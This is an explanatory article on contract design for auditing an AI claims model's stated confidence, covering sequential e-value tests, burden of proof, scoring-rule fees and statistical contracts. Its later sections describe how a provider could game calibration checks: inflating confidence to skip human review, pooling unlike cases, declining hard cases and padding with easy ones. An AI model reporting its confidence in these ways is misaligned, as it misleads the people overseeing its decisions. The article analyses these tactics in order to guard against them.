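The insurer chooses the stake λ before seeing the outcome. Suppose it suspects that decisions marked 90% are right only 85% of the time. A suitable stake is (0.90 − 0.85)/(0.90 × 0.10), or about 0.556. Each right decision then multiplies the capital by 0.944, and each wrong one multiplies it by 1.5.

| Decision | Outcome | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | $0.94 |
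| 2 | Right | $0.89 |
| 3 | Wrong | $1.34 |
| 4 | Right | $1.26 |
| 5 | Wrong | $1.90 |

If the true accuracy is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.944 + 0.1 × 1.5, which is 1, apart from rounding. A multiplier whose average is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested is an e-value. The running product of such multipliers is a test martingale if the average is exactly 1, and a test supermartingale if the average can be lower, as it is here when the provider does better than promised.

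The guarantee comes from a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. If the provider is calibrated, the chance that the insurer's capital *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler could profit on average from a fair game by starting with $1 and stopping at $20, which is impossible. The contract can therefore declare a breach as soon as the capital reaches $20, and the false-alarm rate is at most 5% however often the insurer checks. The provider can also track the capital and recalibrate its model when the figure reaches $5, before it owes anything.

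At a true accuracy of 85%, the capital typically grows by about 1.2% per decision and passes $20 after about 245 decisions, though luck can make this much faster or slower. Within 400 decisions, the bet detects the problem a little over 80% of the time, compared with 91% for a single fixed test. The detection rate is lower because the bet can be stopped at any point.

The contract has to settle several details of the betting:

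- **The size of the bet.** If the true accuracy is 88%, a bet designed for 85% slowly loses money and may never reveal the problem. A bet designed for 88% would succeed after about 1,400 decisions. The insurer can split its dollar between the two, or use a rule that learns from past outcomes. Henzi and colleagues use isotonic regression, the staircase method for recalibrating confidences, to set each new bet.

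- **The order of the cases.** The final capital can depend on the order if the bets adapt, so a party that chose the order afterwards could search for a favourable one. The time at which each claim arrived is an obvious order to specify.

- **The starting date.** Compliance drains the capital. After 1,000 decisions at 90% accuracy, a typical balance is about $0.00002, and a fall to 85% would then take more than 1,100 decisions to detect instead of 245. The parties could restart the bet every year and accept a 5% false-alarm rate per year. Farran's method instead reserves part of the stake for every possible starting date, which keeps the lifetime guarantee but requires stronger evidence for later dates. It also looks only for changes in calibration, so a model that was overconfident from the first day would never trigger it.

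- **Several bands or groups.** The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so the insurer can divide its dollar among bands and types of claim. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, run several such tests side by side on wind-speed forecasts, each aimed at a different fault. The contract must also say what a bad result in one group means. *Bet on Features* (2026), which covers audits of forecasters, ranks calibration overall as the weakest requirement and calibration on every listed feature as the strongest. Overconfidence on flood claims would break the strong promise but not necessarily the weak one.

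An auditor can also choose which decisions to label as the evidence comes in. Two recent methods for evaluating language models do this while keeping the guarantee. *CELEUS* (2026) can use a cheaper model's predictions to find informative cases. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the auditor has to limit its bets if some questions have a tiny chance of selection. A contract that allowed selective labelling would therefore need to require a log of the selection probabilities as well as the answers.

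### Sequential tests on weather and inflation forecasts

Arnold and colleagues tried e-values on forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rain at 22 German weather stations, one to three days ahead. They fitted statistical corrections to the raw forecasts on data up to 2008, then tested the corrected forecasts on more than 1,800 days per station, up to March 2014. Each forecast gives a full range of possible values, so the test is based on where in that range the outcome fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, outcomes fall evenly across the range, with a tenth of them in the lowest tenth, and so on.

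The one-day wind forecasts at Schwerin were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction at the end of 2011, so the errors cancelled out and the forecasts looked almost perfectly calibrated over the whole period. The e-value had passed 10 million when the bias changed direction, but it finished close to zero. On Helgoland, an island in the North Sea, the temperature forecasts were biased mainly from January to June, and the evidence of bias grew during those months each year. A contract should therefore count the first time the e-value crosses the threshold as a breach, whatever its value at the end of the year.

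In simulations with 360 forecasts, Arnold and colleagues found that e-values had similar power to established tests when testing could stop as soon as the e-value crossed the rejection threshold. E-values had less power when only the final value was used.

In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied the method to nine forecasting models, using 470 monthly forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area. For comparison, they ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test applied once to the whole sample.

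One model that forecast euro-area inflation a month ahead passed the standard test, with a p-value of 0.815. Its e-value stayed near 1 for most of the period, then began rising in late 2022 and reached about 10 million, because the model's forecast ranges were too narrow during the inflation surge. Three Bayesian vector autoregressions, which are more complex models, were overconfident in most regions and at most horizons. For the United States, the evidence against them grew sharply during the 2008–2009 financial crisis.

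The e-values lost power for US forecasts more than a month ahead, while the standard test gave p-values of 0.001 to 0.005 for a simple no-change forecast. Those low p-values are not conclusive, because the standard test assumes independent outcomes and these forecasts overlap. Both applications had only one outcome per day or month. The insurer has thousands, which gives it much more evidence but makes it more vulnerable to errors shared across many claims.

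### Late outcomes

The insurer may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. If it tests whatever has settled so far, it may get a biased sample, because simple claims settle first. Suppose 80% of January's claims settle by April, and the model is right on 95% of those and 70% of the rest. The April test would show 95% accuracy, but the accuracy across all of January's claims is 90%. The contract can avoid this by requiring the insurer to test each month's claims together on a fixed date, and by stating how to treat claims that are still open.

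Delay also weakens the guarantee behind e-values. When the model assesses March's claims, nobody knows the outcomes of January's, so a fault that affects both months can look like two separate pieces of evidence. Arnold and colleagues deal with a delay of *h* periods by splitting the data into *h* separate series. With a three-month delay, the insurer would put a third of its dollar on the series January, April, July and October, and a third on each of the series starting in February and March. To let the parties stop the test at any time, the method averages the highest value each series has reached and multiplies the usual threshold by *e* ln *h*, where *e* is about 2.718. The threshold rises from $20 to about $60 for a three-month delay and about $135 for a twelve-month delay.

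An older correction assumes the worst outcome for every open bet. Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel used it in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021), which compares two forecasters of the same yes-or-no event. It would be far too cautious for the insurer. If 100 decisions were open, it would treat them all as right and multiply the capital by 0.944<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.003.

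### Correlated outcomes

A hailstorm can produce hundreds of similar claims, and a model that misjudges one of them may misjudge them all. Standard formulas count each as separate evidence. If claims come in clusters of *k* and the correlation between outcomes within a cluster is ρ, then *n* labels are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With clusters of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, 400 labels are worth about 138. If the parties ignore this, the real false-alarm rate of their 5% test is about 17%. They can widen the margin to allow for it, or sample one claim from each cluster. The betting test has the same weakness, because it assumes that each stated probability is right given the outcomes already counted.

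Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates shared shocks from faults in a model's judgement of individual cases. When interest rates fall, many homeowners repay their mortgages early, so a model can underestimate the number of repayments while still ranking the borrowers well. Xu tests for each problem separately. One test checks the overall level of repayments. The other takes each month's total as given and checks only which loans were repaid, so a shock that affects every loan equally doesn't change the result.

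Xu ran monthly tests, each on 20,000 US home loans, using data from January 2016 to August 2025 from Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored mortgage buyer. The level test crossed its threshold in January 2018 both for a model retrained every year and for one unchanged since 2015. The main test of which loans were repaid stayed below its threshold for both models, but a separate rule designed to detect changes flagged a decline in the unchanged model in April 2018. An insurer and its provider could use the same division to assign responsibility, although a wrong overall level costs the insurer money whatever caused it.

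Xu's design also shows how to set a tolerance in advance. Xu registered the permitted decline before downloading the loan data, then used a three-year commissioning period to establish a baseline for how closely repayments normally followed the model's scores. For the overall level, the tolerance was 0.10 on the log-odds scale, or about one percentage point at a stated probability of 90%.

### Tolerance and the burden of proof

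Without a tolerance, a large sample turns trivial faults into breaches. If the insurer had labels for all 6,000 decisions, a 5% test of the 90% promise would, in 82% of months, find a breach by a provider with 89% accuracy, over errors that cost $12,000. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues encountered this problem in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (2022). They built three models to predict low birth weight from US records of 3.9 million births and kept a million births for testing. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, the usual test of calibration, rejected all three with p-values near zero. But one was good enough for most purposes. When it predicted a 5% risk, the true risk was between 4.6% and 6.7%, with 95% confidence across the whole range of predictions.

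Another fault of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test is that its result can depend on how it sorts predictions into groups. For one set of predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, Henzi and colleagues got p-values from 0 to 0.91 by changing the groups, so either side in a dispute could have chosen a grouping that supported its case.

A test can miss a small fault even with a large sample, so passing it does not prove calibration. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) reports a simulation with 50,000 cases in which a classical test detected medium and large miscalibration but missed small miscalibration.

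The choice of null hypothesis, the claim a test assumes until the evidence contradicts it, determines who has the burden of proof. If the null is that the model is calibrated, the insurer has to prove a breach, whereas if the null is that the model is miscalibrated by more than the tolerance, the provider has to prove that it is good enough. Dimitriadis and colleagues provide a band of plausible accuracies for each stated probability, which can be used for either test. They recommend at least 5,000 cases for a usefully narrow band. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) extends the approach to other predicted averages.

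The two tests can leave a wide range of results in which neither side can prove its case. Suppose the provider promises 90% accuracy with a tolerance of two points, and the parties have 400 labels. The insurer needs 349 or fewer right answers to prove that accuracy is below 90%, and the provider needs 363 or more to prove that it is above 88%. If the count falls from 350 to 362, whoever carries the burden of proof loses. A provider with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would reach 363 only about a third of the time. It would need about 2,100 labels to have a 90% chance of passing.

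The burden of proof also affects who wants more labels, because missing labels help the party that doesn't carry it. If the provider had to prove compliance, the insurer, which holds the claim files, could benefit from settling them slowly. That favours making the insurer prove any breach that leads to a payment. Before launch or after a major update, the provider is the better party to carry the burden, because the insurer can supply thousands of closed claims and a false alarm only delays the launch. Bank supervisors reduce the problem by using graded zones instead of a single cutoff.

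The 5% level limits how often a compliant provider fails the test, whereas a civil court usually asks whether a breach is more likely than not. The contract should therefore define breach as failing the agreed test, so that the court doesn't have to work out how likely a breach is from the test result.

With e-values, the parties can run both tests at once. The insurer bets that accuracy is below 88%, and the provider bets that it is above. If true accuracy is 85%, the insurer's capital typically reaches $20 after about 750 decisions, roughly three times as many as without the tolerance. If it is 90%, the provider's capital reaches $20 after about 1,500. At 400 labels a month, the insurer would need about two months and the provider about four.

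## Payment rules that reward honest confidence

A test result matters to the provider only through the payment tied to it, which the parties can set in two ways. They can agree on a threshold, so that the provider refunds a fixed sum if, say, 349 or fewer of 400 sampled decisions marked 90% confident turn out right. Or they can vary the fee with every scored claim, according to its stated confidence and outcome.

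A credit is easy to explain, but it changes a provider's behaviour only near the cutoff. A provider whose 90% decisions are right 80% of the time would still fail the test in about 99 months out of 100 after improving to 83%, so it has little reason to start improving. A provider that expects to pass gains nothing by marking a decision 97% instead of 90%, and marking it 90% helps build a safety margin. A fee for each claim rewards every improvement, and under English law it also looks more like a price than a penalty.

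### A fee for each scored claim

The insurer's $20,000 a month comes to $2 a claim. It could instead pay, in dollars,

$$\text{fee} = 4.90 - 20\,(p-y)^2$$

where *p* is the stated confidence, *y* is the outcome and the squared term is the decision's Brier score. The three invented models from the first example would then earn different amounts, although each is right on 80% of claims.

| Model | Average Brier score | Provider's monthly fee | Insurer's cost of errors and reviews |
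|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.145 | $20,000 | $240,000 |
| Flat | 0.160 | $17,000 | $300,000 |
| Misleading | 0.175 | $14,000 | $360,000 |

Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the provider minimizes its expected deduction by stating the probability it believes. For a decision with a 70% chance of being right, the expected deduction is $4.20 if the provider states 70% and $5.00 if it states 90%.

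This result assumes that the provider can owe money on a bad claim, cares only about its average income, and earns nothing else from the number it reports. Real contracts often violate all three assumptions.

### Limited liability, risk and other income

Under limited liability, the customer never pays less than zero. If the insurer applied that floor to each claim, a provider could earn more by overstating its confidence, because the floor would remove the penalty for overconfidence but keep the reward. A provider that believes a decision is 70% likely to be right would earn an average of $2.17 by stating 70% ($3.10 if right, nothing if wrong) and $3.43 by stating 100% ($4.90 if right, nothing if wrong).

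The contract should therefore apply the floor to the monthly total. The fee then reaches zero only when the average Brier score exceeds 0.245, about the score of a model that states 50% every time. But a fee this size can't compensate the insurer. The misleading model's provider earns $6,000 less than the graded model's, while the insurer's costs are $120,000 higher. To pass on the whole difference, the contract would have to deduct $400 per unit of Brier score instead of $20. If the base fee were adjusted so that the graded model's provider still earned $20,000, the misleading model's provider would owe the insurer $100,000.

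Steeper pay also carries more risk. If the parties label a random 400 of the 10,000 claims and scale up the result, chance alone would typically move the graded model's fee by about $2,200 at the $20 rate and $43,500 at the $400 rate. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows how risk can distort reports. An analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success and is paid 100 minus 100 times the squared error of the forecast. Reporting 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, which a sufficiently cautious analyst would prefer.

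A buyer who knew the analyst's attitude to risk could adjust the payments to restore the incentive to forecast honestly. Without that knowledge, the buyer has only poor options. Liu and Saona prove that, in their model, the only useful rules that encourage honesty at every degree of risk aversion pay one amount if the outcome called more likely occurs and a lower amount otherwise. Such a rule pays the same for a 60% forecast as for a 90% one. For a large provider with thousands of small, independent claims, the distortion under the Brier fee should be slight. It would matter more for a small firm, or when one hailstorm could make hundreds of decisions wrong at once.

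Other income that depends on the reported confidence is a bigger threat. The insurer might also pay $1 for each claim that skips human review, much as some customers pay for each conversation an AI agent resolves. If the graded model's provider believes that 4,000 of its decisions are each 65% likely to be right, marking one of them 85% adds 80 cents to the expected deduction but earns $1 because the claim skips review. Doing this for all 4,000 would gain the provider $800. The insurer would save $120,000 in reviews but accept 1,400 wrong decisions that cost it $280,000.

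*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses this kind of double payment, in which a report earns a score and also wins approval to act. In its running example, the principal wants to approve any action with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is valuable enough that an agent with exactly a 40% chance would report 70% to get it. The principal can respond by approving only reports of at least 70%. Agents with less than a 40% chance would then lose more on their score by exaggerating than approval is worth to them, so the principal approves exactly the actions it wants to. However, every agent with a chance between 40% and 70% reports 70%, so the reports are no longer calibrated.

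The insurer couldn't use this remedy at the $20 rate, because the bar would have to be above 100%. At $100 per unit, the bar would be 95%. The insurer would do better to drop the $1 bonus and pay the same whether or not a human reviews the claim.

Economic forecasters can face a similar conflict. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* models employers who pay for accuracy and for the publicity that a correct forecast brings. In this model, forecasters with identical information publish different predictions. A report can also influence the outcome used to score it, for example if nobody rechecks claims marked 99%. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) finds that standard proper scoring rules can then reward misreporting, though a larger penalty for failing an audit brings the optimal report closer to the truth.

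### Paying for the cost of finding out more

Even an honest provider may not bother to collect fresh data. *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) studies a forecaster who can increase precision at a constant cost per unit, when the buyer can verify neither the cost nor the precision. The buyer has to pay for the right amount of learning as well as for a truthful report. Osband found that competition between forecasters tends to help much more than letting them reveal their expertise by choosing among contracts. An insurer could create some competition by sending the same sample of claims to two providers.

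All proper scoring rules reward an honest report of what the forecaster knows, but as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out, they don't all give the same incentive to learn more. With the Brier fee, the incentive depends on the rate. If upkeep costs *C* a month and lowers the average Brier score by Δ over *n* claims, the rate *b* has to satisfy

$$b \ge \frac{C}{n\,\Delta}$$

Moving from the flat model to the graded one lowers the score by 0.015. At $20 per unit over 10,000 claims, that is worth $3,000 a month to the provider, enough for 100 labels at $30 each. If the improvement cost $10,000 a month, the rate would have to be at least $67 for the provider to break even. The insurer would save $60,000, so it could afford to pay more.

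Other rules can create a stronger incentive to do research with the same maximum payment. In another of Liu and Saona's examples, an analyst starts at 50%, and research moves her belief to 75% or 25%. If payments must lie between 0 and 1, doing the research raises her expected pay from 0.75 to 0.8125 under the quadratic rule. Under a rule that pays 1 if the outcome falls on the side of 50% she chose, and 0 otherwise, it raises her expected pay from 0.50 to 0.75. The second rule's incentive is four times as large, but it pays her the same whether she reports 60%, 75% or 90%.

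*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) also finds that the quadratic rule can be very far from optimal for inducing effort. But *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) identifies settings where the buyer doesn't know what information the forecaster might find and the quadratic or logarithmic rule is the best choice. If the insurer expects its review threshold to change, it needs the actual number, so it would have to accept the weaker incentive.

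### Optimal contracts as statistical tests

A separate line of research covers how to pay for hidden effort when the customer sees only the quality of the work. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) models a customer who pays a provider to train a classifier. The provider privately decides how many labelled examples to buy, and the customer sees how many test cases the classifier gets right. With a flat fee, the provider makes the most profit by buying as few examples as possible.

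If the provider has just two options, a costly one and a cheap one, the contract with the smallest maximum payment is all or nothing. It pays a bonus *B* when the result is more likely under the costly option than under the cheap one, where

$$B = \frac{c_{\text{high}} - c_{\text{low}}}{\mathrm{TV}}$$

The numerator is the difference in cost. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two options' probabilities for the same set of results. The same rule is also the best statistical test for telling the options apart. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, its false-alarm and missed-detection rates add up to 1 − TV, and no test has a lower sum.

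In the insurer's case, suppose upkeep costs the provider $3,000 a month and keeps the decisions it makes with 90% confidence right 90% of the time, while neglect lets accuracy fall to 85%. With 100 labels, the contract pays a bonus if 88 or more answers are right. A diligent provider earns it in about 80% of months and a neglectful one in 25%, so the bonus has to be about $5,400 to make upkeep worthwhile. With 400 labels, those rates become 94% and 7%, and a bonus of about $3,400 is enough. The larger sample lowers the expected payment by roughly $1,100, but the 300 extra labels cost $9,000. If the insurer only wants to motivate its provider, a larger bonus is therefore cheaper than a larger sample. However, with 100 labels a diligent provider misses the bonus one month in five, which may be acceptable for a bonus but not for a finding of breach.

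Saig and colleagues also tested what happens when the customer has to estimate how accuracy improves with training data. Underestimating the improvement led to modest losses, but overestimating it even slightly could make accuracy collapse, because the provider's best response to an unrealistic target was to use the smallest dataset. A calibration target copied from a sales presentation could have the same effect. A pilot on the insurer's own closed claims is a better guide, and the insurer should set the target slightly below the pilot's result.

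The provider of a hosted language model can choose among more than two models to run, and only the provider knows what each costs. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, design payments that work for any costs below a known limit. These contracts correspond to tests that distinguish the promised model from all the cheaper ones at once. For three sizes of CodeLlama, an open code-writing model, uncertainty about costs raised the required payment by about 15%. The contract for an easy set of programming problems was more expensive than the one for a harder set, because the large model outperformed the small ones by less on the easy problems.

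Evaluation costs money too. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) lets the customer check a cheap signal first and pay for a detailed evaluation only when it is worthwhile. In an example from *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), the cheap signal is the length of the answer. The customer inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for each one judged favourable, but pays $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. An insurer could use a sudden change in the reported confidences on old claims as its cheap signal, and buy extra labels when one appears.

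### Contracts the customer can leave at any time

The contracts above last for a fixed period, but many customers can cancel a subscription or stop using an interface whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that two natural payment rules can fail when customers have this freedom. Its figures come from results on 50 software-repair tasks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of the tasks at $27.03 a task, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at $8.05.

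The first rule pays the provider for each success. If the customer leaves after the first solved task, the provider gets one payment whichever model it runs. Reaching that success would cost about $44 on average with Opus and $16 with Sonnet, so the provider prefers Sonnet however high the payment is. More generally, the cheaper model is more profitable under this exit rule whenever the ratio of costs (here 3.36) exceeds the ratio of success rates (1.22).

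The second rule pays a large sum only if every task succeeds, which is the cheapest way to motivate the provider over a fixed period. But a customer who leaves at the first failure pays nothing. The provider then loses about $69 with Opus and $16 with Sonnet, so it again chooses Sonnet.

Velasevic and colleagues replace both rules with a payment based on the likelihood ratio

$$M = \left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{\text{successes}} \left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right)^{\text{failures}}$$

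where *p* is the promised model's success rate and *q* is the cheap one's. *M* compares how well the two models explain the results so far. The provider receives a fixed sum *B* when the customer leaves if *M* is at most 1, and nothing otherwise. In this example, each success multiplies *M* by 0.82 and each failure by 1.28, so a provider whose customer leaves after 25 tasks needs at least 14 successes.

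The sum *B* is again the extra cost divided by the total variation distance, but now takes the largest value over every rule the customer might use for leaving. It would be $18.98 divided by 0.11, or about $173, for a customer certain to leave after one task, and about $1,130 for one certain to stay for 25 tasks. A contract that allows any exit within those 25 tasks therefore needs a *B* of at least about $1,130.

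Requiring *M* to be at most 1 is harsh on honest providers. The contract can instead pay whenever *M* is at most 1/α. A provider that runs the promised model then loses its payment with probability at most α, no matter when the customer leaves. E-values give the same protection in a test for breach. However, a more lenient rule requires a larger *B* to deter providers from using the cheap model.

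Velasevic and colleagues also designed a contract to favour Claude Sonnet 4.5 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both at high settings, and found that it deterred the use of every other Claude model on the leaderboard. In an invented example, however, a contract aimed at one cheap model failed to deter the use of some alternatives that were both less accurate and more expensive. All of these results were calculated from published accuracies and costs, not observed among providers working under such contracts. They also assume that the customer has enough bargaining power to set the terms. In practice the provider usually writes them. *Agent-Designed Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) analyses this situation and shows that a provider can still earn trust by offering a menu of payments tied to outcomes, designed so that the provider has no reason to deliver less than the customer chose.

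### Paying a share of the value

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an even simpler contract, which pays the provider a fixed share of the value of its output. The provider secretly chooses both a model and how many tokens to use. As the share rises, the provider uses more tokens and may eventually switch to the better model. For two small Llama models on mathematics problems, the theory predicted a switch at a share of 37%, and a learning algorithm playing the provider switched at 41%. For another pair, a switch would have required 133% of the value, more than the buyer could afford to pay. Sreenivas and Larson set the models' costs themselves, mostly to produce a switch, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about real prices.

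The insurer could share its savings in the same way. Accepting a right decision saves a $30 review, and accepting a wrong one costs a net $170. With a 10% share, the provider would earn $3 for each right decision marked 85% or more and lose $17 for each wrong one, with no adjustment for reviewed claims. Its expected gain from marking a decision 85% or more is 20*q* − 17 dollars, which is positive only when *q* exceeds 85%, so it has no reason to overstate its confidence in weaker decisions. Over a month, the provider would earn $6,000 with the graded model, earn nothing with the flat model, and lose $6,000 with the misleading model. These amounts would be added to or subtracted from any base fee the parties agreed.

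This contract can also have a switching point, below which small increases in the share don't change which model the provider uses. If moving from the flat model to the graded one costs the provider $8,000 a month, a 10% share won't persuade it to switch, but a 14% share will.

### From correct answers to honest confidence

The AI contracts in these research papers pay for accurate classifiers, code that passes its tests, or text that an evaluator rates highly, but none pays for calibration. A provider could collect every bonus even if its model stated 99% confidence in every answer.

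First, the choice of signal determines how large the bonus has to be. The graded and misleading models are equally accurate, so no bonus based on overall accuracy could make a provider prefer the graded one. The Brier score can separate them, but it is so noisy that doing so with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate would take about 530 labels drawn from all claims. Checking only decisions marked 90%, where one model is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, would take about 100 labels. The Brier score is useful when the insurer doesn't know which fault to expect. The betting version of Velasevic and colleagues' audit accepts any bounded score, so it could use 1 minus the squared error, with a promised average such as 0.855.

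Second, the provider now supplies part of the evidence, because its stated confidence counts toward the score. A test of code either passes or fails, but a provider can adjust its stated confidence as it watches its score, and an all-or-nothing bonus gives it a reason to gamble. Suppose one claim remains and the provider gets its bonus only if the squared error on that claim is at most 0.04. It believes its decision is 70% likely to be right. If it states 70%, the error will be at least 0.09 and it will lose the bonus. If it states 80%, it has a 70% chance of getting the bonus. The fee for confidence should therefore rise and fall in proportion to the score. A bonus with a cutoff is safer for things the provider can't restate case by case, such as accuracy on a fixed set of closed claims.

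Third, a provider paid only by the Brier score could knowingly give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and collect the full fee. For the insurer's yes-or-no decisions, the contract can prevent this by treating "refuse at 10%" as "pay at 90%". Open-ended answers need a separate reward for being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* includes one when training models to state their confidence. If a right answer earns an extra *v* and the confidence fee deducts *b* times the squared error, an honest provider with a chance *q* of being right expects *vq* − *bq*(1 − *q*), plus any base fee. For this payment to rise with *q* over the whole range from 0 to 1, *v* must be at least *b*.

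### Strong pay and unmeasured quality

Even a perfectly honest score covers only part of what the insurer buys. The provider's engineers might also improve the letters that explain refusals to claimants, or protect personal data. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in 1991. When an agent divides its effort between a task the principal can measure and one it can't, strong pay for the first draws effort away from the second. In their model, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

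$$\alpha = \frac{v_1 - v_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are how much the principal values extra effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*<sub>11</sub> and *C*<sub>22</sub> are how quickly the cost of extra work on each task rises as the agent does more of that task, and *C*<sub>12</sub> is how quickly it rises as the agent does more of the other. The agent's dislike of risk is *r*, and σ<sup>2</sup> is the noise in the measurement.

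If the agent is risk-neutral and *C*<sub>22</sub> = 1, *C*<sub>12</sub> = 0.5 and *v*<sub>1</sub> = 1, the best rate is 1 when the unmeasured task has no value, 0.5 when the two tasks are equally valuable, and zero when the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one. In that last case, the principal should pay a flat fee, even though it could measure the first task perfectly.

Tying a lot of pay to calibration does the most harm when the tasks compete for the same engineers or computing budget and the insurer has no other way to protect the neglected work. If the tasks support each other, *C*<sub>12</sub> is negative and the best rate is higher. For example, cleaning the claims data could improve both the confidence figures and the letters.

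The insurer can also make some of the neglected work part of the contract. It could have a reviewer grade 50 letters a month against a minimum standard and pay the Brier fee in full only if the letters pass. Scoring a random sample of all claims would stop the provider from neglecting rare types that a convenient sample would miss. If nobody can check the work at a reasonable cost, as with careful handling of personal data, the insurer can better protect it by paying less for each improvement in the Brier score.

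## How a provider can pass the test without being calibrated

A provider that knows the metric and the payment rule can raise its score without improving its model. Several ways of doing this involve no false statement about any single claim, so the insurer would have trouble calling them fraud and has to rule them out in the contract.

### Reporting the average and pooling unlike cases

The easiest way to pass is to state the average rate for every case, as the flat model does. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 50% every day has zero calibration error, and so does one who predicts each day correctly with certainty.

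Averaging can also hide a fault. If the misleading model's provider replaced every confidence figure with the average, 80%, the ECE would fall from 0.12 to zero without any improvement in the model. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that, under all the established calibration measures, replacing every forecast with the forecasts' average never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes. The contract can block this tactic with the required improvement in Brier score, which no constant forecast can achieve.

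Pooling is harder to spot. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on 3,000 claims and always right on another 3,000. If the provider marks all 6,000 at 90%, the band is right 90% of the time, as promised. The insurer accepts all of them and loses $120,000 to 600 errors. If the provider had marked the two groups at 80% and 100%, the insurer would have reviewed the first 3,000 for $90,000 and accepted the rest at no cost.

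*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies forecasters who want to influence a decision but have to pass a calibration test. They can merge groups of cases however they like, as long as they report the true average for each merged group. A provider that earned $1 for each claim that skipped human review could merge its 3,000 certain claims with 9,000 claims at 80% and report 85% for all 12,000. Every claim would then meet the insurer's 85% threshold.

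Testing motor and flood claims separately catches pooling only if the strong decisions are mostly in one group and the weak ones mostly in the other. Pooling always worsens the Brier score, because it lowers resolution, but the penalty may be too small to deter it. On the 6,000 claims above, the score rises from 0.08 to 0.09. At $20 per unit of score on each claim, that costs the provider $1,200, against $3,000 in extra bonuses. This is another reason to drop the bonus. The insurer should also keep the right to search the log for patterns. If details in the claim files predict which decisions in the 90% band will be wrong, the model could have separated the strong decisions from the weak ones.

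### Declining hard cases and adding easy ones

A provider can also improve its score by declining uncertain claims. The graded model has a Brier score of 0.145 over all 10,000 claims, but 0.09 on the 6,000 it marks at 90%. Suppose it declined the other 4,000 as too uncertain, and the contract used the score on answered claims to set the month's fee for all 10,000. The fee from the previous section, $4.90 a claim less $20 times the squared error, would rise from $20,000 to $31,000. The insurer would have reviewed those 4,000 claims anyway, so it would pay $11,000 more for the same service.

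If the insurer paid only for answered claims, the provider would get $18,600 and lose by declining. But it would still decline any decision with less than about a 57% chance of being right, because at these rates the expected fee would be negative. The contract can prevent this by scoring each refusal as a forecast of 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whatever the outcome. An honest forecast of *q* has an expected squared error of *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 0.25, so declining never improves the provider's expected score.

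The opposite trick is to add cases that the model can't get wrong. Suppose it is right on only 85% of the 6,000 decisions it gives 90% confidence. If it also reports 3,000 routine findings at 90%, such as whether the claimant signed the form, and gets them all right, then 8,100 of 9,000 are right and the band passes. An agent that states its confidence after every step would generate such findings without anyone intending to cheat. The contract should count one final decision for each claim the insurer submits, and neither side should be able to add or remove cases afterwards. This rule also stops the insurer from filling the sample with its hardest claims.

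### Foster and Vohra's theorem

A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing even the average rate, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998. She has to see each outcome before making the next forecast and choose her forecasts partly at random. She can then guarantee a calibration error close to zero in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an opponent who knows her method. Several journals had rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true", according to Hart (2022) in *Calibrated Forecasts*.

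Foster and Vohra note in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who doesn't randomize her forecasts can be made to fail the test. An opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever her forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 points.

If the forecaster can randomize, she can work from her own record. Suppose it has rained on five more days than forecast among those she marked 60%, and on four fewer among those she marked 70%. She tosses a weighted coin and announces 60% with probability 4/9 and 70% with probability 5/9. Rain would worsen her record if she announced 60% and improve it if she announced 70%, and a dry day would do the reverse. The opponent has to choose the weather before seeing the coin, and with these weights the expected harm and benefit almost cancel whether it rains or not. She can always find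 a suitable pair of neighbouring values, or one value with a perfect record, because the only possible error is too much rain at 0% and too little at 100%.

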